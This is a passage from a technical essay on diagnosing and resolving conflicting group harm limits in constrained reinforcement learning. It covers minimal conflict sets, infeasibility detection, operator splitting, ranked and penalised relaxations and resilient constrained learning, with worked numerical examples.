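The size of a minimal conflict set depends on how many free parameters the policy has. Suppose the company used only the styles of A and B. A single number, x_A, would then describe the policy, and each group's limit would allow an interval of values. If several intervals have no point in common, the one that ends first and the one that starts last do not overlap. Any conflict would therefore include two limits that cannot both be met, however many groups there are.

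With three styles, the policy has two free dimensions, because the third share follows from the other two. The possible shares form a triangle, and each limit now allows a region of it. Any two of the regions for A, B and C overlap, but no point lies in all three.

Helly's theorem, which Eduard Helly discovered in 1913, holds in any number of dimensions. If finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no common point, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no common point. The policies that meet one harm limit form a convex set, again because policies can be randomised. A minimal conflict set therefore has at most d + 1 limits, because any larger set of conflicting limits contains a smaller one. Even if a thousand groups read the company's three styles, any conflict among their limits can be proved with three or fewer of them.

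Conflict sets can be as large as the theorem allows. MathWorks' software guide *Investigate Linear Infeasibilities* works through a random problem with 15 variables. The first conflict set the program finds has the maximum of 16 constraints, made up of one inequality and 15 bounds on variables.

In a decision process with S states and A actions, the occupancy measure has S × A entries that must satisfy S equations, which leaves at most S(A − 1) free dimensions. For a grid of 625 cells with four possible moves, this is 1,875, so the bound helps only when there are more limits than that. For a language model, the number is far larger. However, only the dimensions that affect harm matter. If each group's harm is a linear function of k features of the answer, as Gangrade and colleagues assume in their test, the expected harms depend only on the averages of those k features. With ten features,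 no minimal conflict set has more than 11 members, even among 1,024 groups.

### Several conflict sets at once

A problem can contain more than one minimal conflict set. For example, a group E could replace D. Only A's style harms E, again with a probability of 10 percent, and E's limit is 3.9 percent. The company can then give A's style at most 0.39 of the stream, but A's limit requires at least 0.4. The limits for A and E conflict, and so do those for A, B and C.

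The deletion filter returns only one of these sets, and the order of the tests determines which. If it tests A, B, C and E in that order, it returns A and E. If it tests E first, it drops E's limit and returns A, B and C. Chinneck's general rule is that the filter returns the conflict set whose first member comes latest in the list. Limits near the front are therefore more likely to drop out, and a company could make a group look uninvolved by testing its limit first. Running the filter in several orders is a simple safeguard against this.

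To end the conflict, the company has to loosen at least one limit in every conflict set. If it found only the conflict set A, B and C and exempted group C, A and E would still conflict. Exempting A instead would resolve both conflicts. MathWorks repairs its example by finding a conflict set, removing one of its inequalities and repeating, which removes six of the 150 inequalities in six rounds. The program always removes the first inequality on the list, so a smaller repair may exist. Listing every conflict set first is rarely practical because, as *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) notes, their number can grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

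Removing as few limits as possible means keeping the largest set of limits that one policy can meet. Finding this set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of limits. To see why, suppose a system makes many decisions, each of which must harm one of two groups, and every group has a harm limit of zero. A group's limit is then met only if every decision involving that group goes in its favour, so two limits conflict exactly when their groups share a decision. To meet as many limits as possible, the system must find the largest set of groups in which no two share a decision, which is the maximum independent set problem and is known to be NP-hard.

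Chinneck reports that for linear inequalities in general, an efficient method can always find a compatible set at least half as large as the largest one. That guarantee doesn't carry over to harm limits, because it assumes that any constraint can be dropped, and the equations that make the shares a valid policy must be kept. In the construction above, an efficient method with this guarantee for harm limits would also approximate the maximum independent set to within a factor of two, which is impossible unless P = NP.

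Counting the limits that a compromise policy breaks is a poor way to find which limits conflict. Chinneck lists a test problem in which removing one constraint was enough to let all the others be met, but the solution with the smallest total violation broke 212 constraints.

Finding the smallest conflict set, which is the easiest to explain to the people affected, is NP-hard too. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti, 2026) describes an established approach that uses repairs, which are sets of constraints whose removal ends the conflict. Every conflict set shares at least one member with every repair. In the example with E, the smallest repairs are A alone, B with E, and C with E, and the smallest set that shares a member with each is A and E. The method collects repairs, finds the smallest set that shares a member with each,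 and tests it. If that set conflicts, it is the smallest conflict set. If not, the test produces a new repair.

In Fischetti's experiments, this approach found a smallest set and proved it smallest in almost all runs where only the linear constraints could be removed, the case closer to harm limits. It rarely did so when variable bounds and whole-number requirements could also be removed. Searching for the smallest set may bring little benefit over using the set the solver reports. In an earlier study that Fischetti cites, finding the smallest set took about 10,000 times as long, and it was smaller than the solver's set by more than two constraints in only 7 percent of cases.

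### When every test is a training run

The filters assume that each test gives a correct answer. Solving a linear program nearly meets this assumption, but a training run can fail even when the limits are compatible. Chinneck describes the same problem for nonlinear solvers and calls the output of a filter built on them a "minimal intractable subsystem", meaning a minimal set that the solver could not handle with the settings used. A filter built on training runs can therefore leave out a limit that belongs to the conflict or return limits that do not conflict at all.

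Errors are most likely when the limits are barely feasible or barely infeasible. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) reports learning runs with different values of a required reward δ. At 9.5 the constraints were mostly met, and at 9.7 they clearly were not. At 9.575 and 9.6 the result was still unclear after 80,000 iterations. A linear program given the transition probabilities put the true threshold at 9.62, so both unclear cases were feasible.

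The other problem is computation, since a thousand groups would need a thousand training runs. A single run with all the limits in force needs less computation and gives a first indication of which limits conflict. Any infeasibility certificate uses only the limits with positive weight, so those limits conflict among themselves and contain at least one minimal conflict set. The multipliers provide such weights. With D added to the running example, D's harm is always 2 points below its limit, so D's multiplier stays at zero while those for A, B and C keep growing. Once these three pass the certificate test described earlier, three more runs, one for each pair of limits, can show that the set is minimal by meeting both limits in each pair. This check does not depend on interpreting a failed run.

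How quickly the direction of growth becomes clear depends on how the developers measure it. *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* compares three measures: the change from one step to the next, the current values divided by the number of steps, and a similarly scaled average over the whole run. The change per step can become accurate fastest, but only after the algorithm has settled on which constraints are active, and on some problems this takes too long. The paper recommends checking all three regularly, which adds negligible computation. With the simpler updates in the running example, the multipliers swing, so the change in one step is useless and only the change over a full cycle of three steps shows the direction.

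Multipliers can also grow for a while when learning is merely slow, as described earlier. The signals can mislead in other ways too:

- **A positive weight does not prove involvement.** Weights of 0.32 for A, B and C and 0.04 for D are a valid certificate, because the weighted harm is 6.6 percent under every policy and the weighted limit is 6.04. D still has no part in the conflict. The weights that prove the largest excess give D zero.
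- **A zero weight does not prove innocence.** With E in place of D, the policy with the smallest worst excess uses equal shares. E then faces 3.33 percent harm, which is below its limit, so E's weight is zero and its multiplier shows no lasting growth. The conflict between A and E stays hidden behind the larger one. Chinneck warns that discarding zero-weight constraints tends to leave larger conflict sets for this reason.
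- **Relative size depends on units.** If the company measured B's harm per thousand answers and the others' per hundred, B's multiplier would grow a tenth as fast as A's and C's, although B is just as involved.

### Operator splitting for known problems

Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros designed their algorithm so that a single run on an infeasible problem produces both a diagnosis and a usable policy. The method is called Douglas–Rachford splitting because it handles the policy and the limits separately. One set, 𝒟, contains the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. The other, 𝒞, contains all lists of shares that satisfy the limits, whether or not a policy can produce them. The algorithm keeps a running list w, and each round has three steps:

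1. Find the d_k in 𝒟 that maximises the reward minus ‖d − w_k‖² / (2σ), a penalty for moving away from w_k. The setting σ controls how much the reward counts.
2. Find the z_k in 𝒞 that is nearest to 2d_k − w_k.
3. Set w_{k+1} = w_k + z_k − d_k.

If the limits are compatible, d and z converge to the same point, and w also converges. If they conflict, 𝒞 and 𝒟 don't touch, so a gap remains between d and z. Step 3 adds this gap to w in every round, so w diverges at a steady rate. Grontas and colleagues prove that the difference w_k − w_{k+1} converges to a vector v, the smallest shift of 𝒞 that makes it touch 𝒟. When the limits are linear, as harm limits are, d converges to the policy with the highest reward under the shifted limits.

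In the running example, A's limit requires x_B + x_C ≤ 0.6, and the limits for B and C have the same form. Adding the three limits and halving the result shows that shares within the limits sum to at most 0.9, but the shares of a real policy sum to 1. The closest points of the two sets have equal shares, 0.333 each in 𝒟 and 0.3 each in 𝒞. If σ is small, every entry of w falls by 0.033 per round from the second round on, and d stays at equal shares.

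The shift is the smallest when measured in shares, but it may not be the smallest change to the limits. Here it raises the limits for A, B and C by 0.67 points each. It would also raise D's limit by 0.5 points, although D is not in conflict with any other group. To find the limits responsible for the conflict, developers should instead use the multipliers that step 2 produces when it moves the shares into 𝒞. These are positive for A, B and C and zero for D.

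A natural stopping rule would be to report a conflict when w keeps moving by the same amount. Grontas and colleagues reject it because the step can stall at one value for many rounds before reaching its limit. They use d, whose changes always shrink to zero, and report infeasibility when

max |d_{k+1} − d_k| ≤ 10⁻⁶ while C_i(d_k) − b_i > 10⁻⁴ (1 + |b_i|).

Their formula requires the second condition to hold for every limit i, but their explanation requires only that d fails to satisfy the constraints. With D in the running example, the printed formula would never detect the conflict, because D's limit is always met.

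Their experiment with an agent crossing a 25 by 25 grid shows what the algorithm returns. The agent moves in its chosen direction with 95 percent probability and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring cell. One limit is on the discounted probability of collision, and the other is on a measure of path length. This measure equals 1 if the agent never arrives and 0.396 if it takes the fastest route and ignores the obstacles.

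| Path limit | Collision limit | Result | Behaviour of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | Feasible | Reaches the destination |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | Feasible | Takes a longer path to avoid obstacles |
| 0.9 | 0.00002 | Infeasible | Avoids obstacles, and heads for the destination only if it ends up close by |
| 0.6 | 0.00002 | Infeasible | Appears to choose at random between an insufficiently safe route and wandering in an area without obstacles |

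The path limit can be met alone, since 0.396 is below both 0.6 and 0.9. If staying in the open area meets the collision limit, the two limits form a minimal conflict set. The usual tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is five times the strictest collision limit, so it could not reliably separate these cases. Grontas and colleagues used smaller tolerances for the numerically difficult combinations.

The method needs exact transition probabilities and a table with an entry for every combination of state and action, so it can't be used for language models or most robots. Grontas and colleagues leave safe reinforcement learning and neural networks to future work.

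### Towards learned policies

No later method appears to extend this kind of detection to learned policies with separate limits for several groups. The closest work solves parts of the problem. *Best Approximation Optimal Control for Infeasible Double Integrator and Douglas–Rachford Algorithm* (2026) uses the same splitting method to find the best compromise for an infeasible control problem, but one whose equations of motion are known. For one discretisation, the number of iterations rose from 9 to 201 as the problem came closer to feasibility, which suggests that slight conflicts take longer to resolve.

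*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) does use learned policies. It trains a function to estimate, for each state, the worst future violation under the safest possible policy:

V*(s) = min_π max_t h(s_t), starting from s.

Here h measures how far a state violates the safety constraint. If V*(s) is zero or less, some policy stays safe from s onwards, and training maximises reward. Otherwise, training minimises the violation. This test identifies the states from which no policy can stay safe, but not the groups whose limits conflict. A developer could define h as the largest excess over all groups, but the function would then return a single number, from which the developer couldn't tell which limits produced it.

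Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, present an algorithm that does not require Slater's condition. When the constraints come from a fixed distribution, the total shortfall in reward and the total violation grow roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. This result covers limits with a common margin of exactly zero, but the algorithm does not identify which limits are responsible when the margin is negative.

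In a finite decision process, v is zero exactly when the limits are compatible. For convex problems in general, *Coordinate-Update Algorithms can Efficiently Detect Infeasible Optimization Problems* (2023) notes that v can be zero even though no solution exists, which happens when the two sets come arbitrarily close without touching. In richer models, then, a nonzero v still proves that the problem or its dual is infeasible, but a step that shrinks to zero would no longer show that the limits can be met.

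## Loosening limits by the smallest violation or by rank

Once developers know which limits conflict, the obvious rule is to change the limits as little as possible. Let u_i ≥ 0 be the relaxation for group i, the amount by which its limit rises. The rule looks for a policy π with

C_i(π) ≤ b_i + u_i for every group i

and the smallest possible relaxations. With several groups, however, "smallest" has more than one meaning, and the choice between them determines who faces the extra harm.

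### Four measures of change

In the running example, the excesses over the three limits sum to 2 percentage points under every policy, so the relaxations must sum to at least 2 points. Four common measures divide the relaxations as follows.

| Quantity to minimise | Relaxations for A, B, C (points) | Harm to A, B, C (percent) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest relaxation | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 6.67, 6.67, 6.67 | 7.67 |
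| Sum of squared relaxations | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 6.67, 6.67, 6.67 | 7.67 |
| Plain sum, with ties broken by reward | 0, 0, 2 | 6, 6, 8 | 8.2 |
| Number of limits dropped, with ties broken by reward | C's limit dropped | 4, 6, 10 | 9.2 |

The smallest value of the largest relaxation is the number z* from the feasibility test. The sum of squares gives the same result here because it penalises large relaxations more than proportionally. Relaxing one group's limit by 2 points counts as 4, while relaxing three groups' limits by 0.67 points each counts as 1.33 in total. Many mixes tie on the plain sum, as they did with a separate cap on each multiplier, so the choice among them depends on the reward. The last measure ignores the size of a change. Once the company drops C's limit, the best policy gives C's style none of the stream.

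Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis*, part of the solver's manual, describes three measures to minimise: the sum of the violations, the sum of their squares and the number of violated constraints. The solver adds a variable for the violation of each constraint and minimises the chosen measure instead of the original objective. Users can set a separate penalty for each constraint. They can also request a second stage, which optimises the original objective while keeping the measure at its minimum. Without that stage, the reward does not affect the solution, so a solver minimising the plain sum in the running example could put the 2 points on any group or split them.

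The plain sum is also very sensitive to the penalties. If the penalty per point were 0.99 for B's limit and 1 for the others, B's limit would rise by the full 2 points and the others would stay the same. Under the sum of squares, the same penalties would raise B's limit by 0.671 points and the other two by 0.664 each. Breaking ties by reward is not neutral either, because it puts the harm on the group that is least profitable to serve.

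Minimizing the largest relaxation and minimizing the sum of squares can also give different limits. Suppose A's style also suits a fourth group with a limit of 6 percent, so that this group's harm always equals A's. Minimizing the largest relaxation still raises every limit by 0.67 points. The sum of squares now counts A's excess twice, so minimizing it raises the limits for A and the fourth group by 0.4 points and those for B and C by 0.8. Under the sum of squares, listing more groups with the same needs shifts harm onto the others. This matters when developers define hundreds of overlapping groups, because some people belong to many more of the listed groups than others.

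### Units and scaling

A relaxation of one percentage point is a small change to a limit of 8 percent and a large one to a limit of 1 percent. Developers might therefore measure each change as a fraction of the limit. In the running example this makes no difference, because all three limits are 6 percent. Suppose instead that the limits were 8 percent for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. They would again sum to 18, so the relaxations would still have to sum to at least 2 points. The new limits would be:

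| Quantity to minimise | Measured in percentage points (A, B, C) | Measured as a fraction of each limit (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest relaxation | 8.67, 6.67, 4.67 | 8.89, 6.67, 4.44 |
| Sum of squared relaxations | 8.67, 6.67, 4.67 | 9.10, 6.62, 4.28 |
| Plain sum, with ties broken by reward | 8, 6, 6 | 10, 6, 4 |

Fractions protect the groups with the strictest limits. Under the plain sum, switching to fractions moves the entire burden from C to A, which is left with no effective limit. Fractions make sense if developers set strict limits where harm is most serious, but fractions are undefined for a limit of zero.

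A third option is to count the people harmed. Suppose that A and B each have ten times as many readers as C, and that the company minimises the sum of the squares of the number of extra readers harmed in each group. With the original limits of 6 percent, C's limit would rise by 1.96 percentage points and the other two by 0.02 each. This would put nearly all the extra harm on the smallest group, even though the rule sounds impartial. The number of dropped limits is the only measure that doesn't depend on the units.

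### The augmented Lagrangian

Developers can minimise the sum of squares during training, without first testing whether the limits conflict. The method is the augmented Lagrangian, which Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell introduced independently in 1969. It starts with multipliers λ_i of zero or more and a penalty parameter γ > 0, and repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy π that maximises R(π) − (1/2γ) Σ_i max(0, λ_i + γ(C_i(π) − b_i))².
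2. Replace each λ_i with max(0, λ_i + γ(C_i(π) − b_i)).

The second step is ordinary dual ascent with step size γ, but the first step differs. If e_i is group i's excess and the maximum is positive, the squared term equals λ_i e_i + γe_i²/2 plus a constant. The first step therefore applies the usual penalty of λ_i per unit of excess and an extra penalty that grows with the square of the excess. This extra penalty discourages the jumps from one extreme policy to another that plain dual ascent produces.

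In the running example with γ = 1 and multipliers that start at zero, the first round gives harms of 6.43, 6.63 and 6.93 percent. The second and all later rounds give every group 6.67 percent. The multipliers keep growing by 0.67 per round, but the gaps between them stay at the values that offset the differences in reward. The company can therefore stop any time after the second round and publish according to the latest policy.

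This behaviour is an instance of a general theorem. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, proved that the method converges to the solutions of the "closest feasible problem":

maximise R(π) among the policies that minimise Σ_i max(0, C_i(π) − b_i)².

The method first makes the sum of squared violations as small as possible, then uses the reward only to choose among policies that tie. If the limits are compatible, the smallest sum is zero and the method solves the original problem.

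The theorem requires that the objective and the constraints be convex, that the closest feasible problem have a finite value, and that there be no direction in which the solution can move forever without worsening either the objective or the constraints. A finite Markov decision process meets these conditions when the unknowns are the shares of time in its occupancy measure, since reward and harm are linear in the shares and the shares are bounded. The algorithm's values of γ must also have an infinite sum, as a constant γ does, and any errors in the first step must shrink fast enough. With a constant γ, the violations then approach their limiting values at least as fast as 1/√k after k rounds, and so does the reward if the constraints are linear.

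The result also depends on how developers write the constraints. Andrews and colleagues write one set of linear constraints in three ways and get three different closest feasible problems. For decision processes, the important choice is whether to enforce the equations that make the shares a valid policy exactly in the first step or to give them their own multipliers. In the running example, the second choice would spread the violation over the three limits and the requirement that the shares sum to 1. With shares written as fractions and harms in percent, the method would settle on shares that sum to 1.19, which is impossible for a real stream.

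The theorem does not cover neural networks. A network's expected harms are not convex functions of its weights, so gradient training may stop at a policy far from the best one for the first step. The theorem requires the errors in that step to shrink towards zero, and estimating harms from a fixed number of samples adds errors that do not. A trained network could therefore settle at a larger total violation than necessary, without any sign of this during training. In *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization*, Dai and Zhang (2021) had proved a related convergence result under stricter assumptions and listed the non-convex case as an open question.

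### Ranked limits

All the measures so far treat the groups alike, apart from any penalties the developers choose. Developers can instead rank the limits. They first minimise the violation at the highest rank, then the violation at the next rank among the policies that achieve the first minimum, and so on. Finally, they use the reward to choose among the remaining policies.

If the company ranks C's limit first and puts A and B together in second place, using the sum of squares within that rank, C's style gets 0.4 of the stream, which keeps C at 6 percent. The other 0.6 is split evenly, so A and B face 7 percent each, and the reward is 7.4. If the company also ranks A above B, A stays at 6 percent and B goes the full 2 points over its limit. With three separate ranks, the group in last place always ends at 8 percent. The order A, B, C gives the same policy as the plain sum with ties broken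 by reward, so the company could reach that outcome without stating a ranking.

The burden on low-ranked groups grows with the number of groups. If ten groups each had their own style and a limit of 6 percent, loosening the limits equally would leave them all at 9 percent. A strict ranking would keep the first two at 6 percent and leave the third at 8 and the other seven at 10, the same level as if those seven had no limits. Who may set the ranking therefore matters a great deal, and a later section covers this.

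### Methods for training with ranked limits

Ranked objectives have a longer history in reinforcement learning than ranked violations. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a policy on the first objective and then, more slowly, on the second, while keeping the loss on the first from rising more than a small tolerance above its current value. Without the tolerance, no policy would keep the first loss strictly below its limit, so Slater's condition would fail. The tolerance shrinks to zero during training.

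Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank several safety limits in *LexiSafe*. Their method learns from recorded data because trial and error with a car or a power grid can be dangerous. It first meets the highest-ranked limit, then the next, and finally raises the reward. In a driving simulator, they ranked the limit on crashes above the limit on speeding in one experiment and reversed the order in another. In both, the method met the first limit before it turned to the second, and it stayed within both limits while the reward rose. They also trained on a single score, the reward minus a weighted sum of crashes and speeding. With the weight on speeding fixed at 1, they tried weights on crashes from 10 to 5,000, and none gave a satisfactory policy.

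That experiment shows that ranking can be easier to tune than a weighted sum, but it does not test a conflict, since the final policies met both thresholds. The formal definition does not cover conflicts either. Each phase chooses only from policies that meet every earlier threshold, so if no policy does, later phases have no policies to choose from. To handle a conflict, a method has to minimise the violation of a limit it cannot meet.

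*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) uses two penalty parameters to rank constraints. γ_B applies to the higher-ranked constraints and γ_A to the lower-ranked ones, and the ratio γ_A/γ_B goes to zero during training. In the convex case, the policy converges to one that satisfies the higher-ranked constraints exactly, violates the others as little as possible given that, and optimises the original objective among the policies that remain.

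In the running example with C ranked first, the policies track the relaxations that minimize γ_A(u_A² + u_B²) + γ_B u_C². When γ_A/γ_B is 1, C's limit rises by 0.67 points, as it does without a ranking. At a ratio of 0.1 it rises by 0.10, and at 0.01 by 0.01, while the relaxations for A and B approach 1 point each. γ_A may shrink, but its sum over all rounds must be infinite, or training would stop reducing the lower-ranked violations too early. The theorem also assumes that some policy meets all the higher-ranked constraints.

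Andrews and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that learns to imitate a programmed expert driver. A pedestrian sometimes steps onto a crossing. A car at speed v with free distance d ahead must decelerate at a rate of at least v²/(2d) to stop in time, but a second constraint caps total acceleration, including braking, at 2.5. The two constraints conflict whenever d is less than v²/5. They ranked the pedestrian constraint first, trained neural networks on 1,000 expert drives, some of which ended in collisions, and then ran 2,000 test drives.

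| Driver | Collision rate | Acceleration limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 18% | Sometimes broken |
| Network with the pedestrian constraint ranked first | 0% | Broken as little as possible, according to the theory |
| Network with both constraints treated equally | 14% | Broken, but less than by the expert |
| Network with the acceleration limit only | 31% | Met |

Treating the constraints equally produced a compromise that fully satisfied neither. The network trained without the pedestrian constraint did worse than its teacher because it could no longer brake as hard. The network trained with ranked constraints had no collisions. If the test drives were independent, this is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence. The networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so the result is some evidence that the method can work without convexity.

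This is still a test on one small simulated track, and few people would dispute how to rank the two limits in conflict, a pedestrian's safety and a cap on acceleration. The experiment also does not show how much the shrinking ratio contributed. The ratio fell from 1/3 to 1/45 over 15 rounds, but the comparison did not include a network with a fixed ratio of, say, 1/45, so a constant heavier penalty might have worked just as well.

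Yamakawa, Yamanaka and Yamashita (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints*, take a different route to the same kind of solution. They compute the relaxations separately in every round by solving a smaller problem,

minimise σ₁‖s₁‖² + σ₂‖s₂‖² over all shifts (s₁, s₂) that make the constraints feasible,

where s₁ shifts the higher-priority constraints and s₂ the others. The weight σ₁ grows much faster than σ₂, so the shifts approach the ones that a strict ranking would give. Each round then applies one step of the augmented Lagrangian to the shifted problem. This framework doesn't need the higher-priority constraints to be feasible. If they conflict among themselves, it minimises their violation first.

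Their test was a flow problem on a grid of 400 nodes, with supply along the top row and demand along the bottom. They halved the supply and gave priority to meeting demand and balancing the flow at the nodes in between. The new method reached its stopping tolerance in nine rounds, as it did on the feasible version, and its multipliers levelled off. A standard augmented Lagrangian had not settled after 20 rounds, when its penalty parameter was about 2 × 10¹³ and its multipliers were above 10¹¹. This does not contradict the 2025 theorem, because the standard version raised its penalty whenever the violation failed to shrink enough, which is bound to keep happening when a constraint cannot be met. With a constant penalty, only the multipliers grow, and the policy can still converge.

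Because of the separate step, the algorithm needs an explicit model of the constraints, which developers of a language model do not have. The theory also covers only the relaxation of linear equalities, and Yamakawa and colleagues leave inequalities to future work. Adding a variable t_i ≥ 0 for unused room can turn a harm limit into an equality, C_i + t_i = b_i. In the running example, however, the optimal shift leaves no unused room for any group. Every t_i is then zero, its lowest allowed value, and the version of Slater's condition in the convergence proof fails.

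### When a tiny gain outweighs any loss

A strict ranking ignores how much the lower ranks lose. In the variant of the running example where reviewers check each group's answers, suppose an extra hour of reviewing could lower either C's harm from 6.01 to 6 percent or A's from 10 to 7 percent. If C ranks first, the hour goes to C, and it would still go to C if a thousand groups were in A's position.

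Philosophers and economists have debated a similar problem with leximin, the principle that gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, then to the second worst-off, and so on. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, consider it implausible because it favours a very small benefit to someone worse off over very large benefits to any number of people who are better off. A fixed ranking of groups is harder to defend than leximin, because it would give the hour of reviewing to C even though C is already much safer than A. Leximin would give the hour to A, which is worst off at 10 percent harm.

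One reply is that a limit, unlike a goal such as minimising harm, can be fully met. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, ranks a principle of equal liberty above the principle that governs economic and social inequalities. He concedes that such an order seems to offend "our sense of moderation and good judgment", but answers that it can work if the earlier principles have a limited application and set definite requirements that people can fulfil. Otherwise the later principles never come into play. C's limit of 6 percent fits this description, because C's priority ends once its harm reaches 6 percent, leaving 0.6 of the stream for the others. But a limit of zero for C would also be definite and achievable, and meeting it would take the whole stream. The reply is therefore convincing only when the top limits leave substantial room for the rest. Developers can check this by computing the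 harms at the lower ranks before they adopt a ranking.

Another reply is to allow some slack. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work in which the user states how much worse than its optimum a higher-ranked objective may be, for instance arriving at most 20 percent later than on the fastest route. If the company allowed C 0.3 percentage points of slack, C's harm would rise from 6 to 6.3 percent, and A's and B's would each fall from 7 to 6.85 percent. In the reviewing example, the hour would go to A, because C's 6.01 percent would be within its slack. But C would still have absolute priority once its harm exceeded the slack, so at 6.31 percent it would again come before everyone else. The same paper reports that variants of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, perform very poorly in most cases when they use ranked thresholds, and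 recommends methods that adjust the policy directly.

Finite weights, including the relaxation costs weighed against reward in the next section, avoid absolute priority. They have the opposite problem: trivial gains to enough well-off people can outweigh a serious loss to the worst-off. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, call both problems tyrannies and prove that avoiding both is difficult. Fleurbaey and colleagues give a version with two conditions. The first is that any gain to a worst-off person outweighs a sufficiently small loss to each of the best-off, however many they are. The second is that large enough gains to everyone else can outweigh a small enough loss to one person. No ordering of outcomes can satisfy both along with three standard conditions: it contains no cycles, it ranks an outcome higher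 if it is better for everyone, and copying the whole population does not change the ranking.

Dropping the condition about copying makes an intermediate rule possible. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe one that weights the best-off person's benefits by 1, the next person's by 2, the next by 4, doubling each time. The worst-off person then always has more weight than everyone else combined, but not infinitely more. However, the rule's ranking of distributions can change with the size of the population. For two people, it ranks benefits of 3 and 10 above benefits of 5 and 5, with weighted totals of 16 and 15. If each person is duplicated, it ranks the equal distribution higher, with totals of 75 and 66. Applied to harm limits, such a rule could give different answers when developers split the same people into more groups.

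*The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports a questionnaire study in which a majority of participants rejected both tyrannies. In many cases, this caused a practical problem in their moral reasoning.

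## Loosening limits at a stated cost: resilient constrained learning

The rules in the previous section change the limits as little as possible and use the reward, if at all, only to break ties. A company may instead want to weigh reward against harm. It might accept a tenth of a point more harm to C for a large gain in reward, but not for a trivial one. To decide such cases consistently, it needs to specify how much extra reward would justify a given increase in harm. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) lets developers specify this beforehand, and training then determines both the policy and how far to loosen each limit.

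### Where the loosening stops

The developers choose a relaxation cost h(u), which states how bad each combination of relaxations is. Hounie and colleagues require it to be smooth and convex, to equal zero when no limit changes, and to rise as the relaxations grow. In terms of reward and harm, the problem is then to

maximise R(π) − h(u) over policies π and relaxations u ≥ 0, subject to C_i(π) ≤ b_i + u_i for every group i.

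This problem has a solution even if the original limits conflict, because some policy meets any set of limits once they are loose enough.

Let R*(u) be the best reward under the loosened limits. The multiplier λ_i is the rate at which this reward rises as group i's limit is loosened. Raising the limit by a further small amount ε therefore gains about λ_i(u)ε in reward and adds (∂h/∂u_i)ε to the cost. Loosening pays as long as the gain is larger, so it stops where

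∂h/∂u_i = λ_i(u).

If the cost of even the first small relaxation exceeds its benefit, u_i stays at zero. Hounie and colleagues call this balance a resilient equilibrium, after ecosystems that adapt to disruption by changing how they work.

The marginal cost never falls as a limit is loosened, because h is convex. The marginal gain never rises, because R* is concave: a coin toss between the best policies for two sets of limits earns the average of their rewards and meets the average of their limits. Hounie and colleagues prove that an equilibrium, where marginal gain and marginal cost balance, always exists and that it is unique if h is strictly convex. The equilibrium loosens a limit very little if meeting it reduces reward only slightly, and further if meeting it reduces reward more. If the limits conflict, the equilibrium loosens them enough that some policy can meet them all.

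### The running example at different prices

Suppose that the company chooses a quadratic cost,

h(u) = (α/2)(u_A² + u_B² + u_C²).

The marginal cost of relaxing group i's limit is then αu_i, so at the equilibrium λ_i = αu_i for every limit that moves. As before, the stream mixes all three styles only if B's multiplier is 0.2 above A's and C's is 0.5 above A's. The excesses sum to 2 points under every policy, so with α = 1

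u_A + (u_A + 0.2) + (u_A + 0.5) = 2,

which gives relaxations of 0.43 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.93 for C. The multipliers have the same values and stay there, whereas without relaxation they would grow without end.

At α = 0.25, the same equations would give A a negative relaxation, which is not allowed, so A's relaxation and multiplier are zero. The multipliers for B and C exceed A's by 0.2 and 0.5, so their relaxations are 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 for B and 0.5/0.25 = 2.0 for C.

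| Relaxation cost | Relaxations for A, B, C (points) | Harm to A, B, C (percent) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 10 | 0.64, 0.66, 0.69 | 6.64, 6.66, 6.69 | 7.68 |
| α = 1 | 0.43, 0.63, 0.93 | 6.43, 6.63, 6.93 | 7.79 |
| α = 0.25 | 0, 0.8, 2.0 | 5.2, 6.8, 8.0 | 8.36 |
| α = 0.05 | 0, 4, 4 | 0, 10, 10 | 10 |
| α = 1, with C's relaxation four times as costly | 0.74, 0.94, 0.31 | 6.74, 6.94, 6.31 | 7.54 |

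A large α brings the relaxations close to the equal division that comes from minimizing the sum of their squares. At α = 0.25 the relaxations sum to 2.8 points, although 2 would be enough to make the limits compatible. The extra 0.8 points push A's harm down to 5.2 percent, below its limit, because answers in A's style earn the most, so they don't protect anyone who needs it. At α = 0.05 the whole stream gets answers in A's style, as it would with no limits.

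In the last row, the cost is (1/2)(u_A² + u_B² + 4u_C²), so the equilibrium requires λ_C = 4u_C. C then gets the smallest relaxation instead of the largest, and the reward is 0.25 lower than with equal weights.

How strongly α discourages loosening a limit depends on the unit of reward. If the company measured reward in units half as large, every reward would double, and α would have to double too to give the same policy. A value of α copied from another system therefore can't show how seriously a developer takes harm.

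### Three updates

To find the equilibrium during training, Hounie and colleagues add one step to the usual alternation between policy and multipliers. In terms of harm limits, each round does the following:

1. Improve the policy by gradient steps on R(π) − Σ_i λ_i C_i(π), with the multipliers held fixed.
2. Adjust each relaxation: u_i ← max(0, u_i − η_u(∂h/∂u_i − λ_i)).
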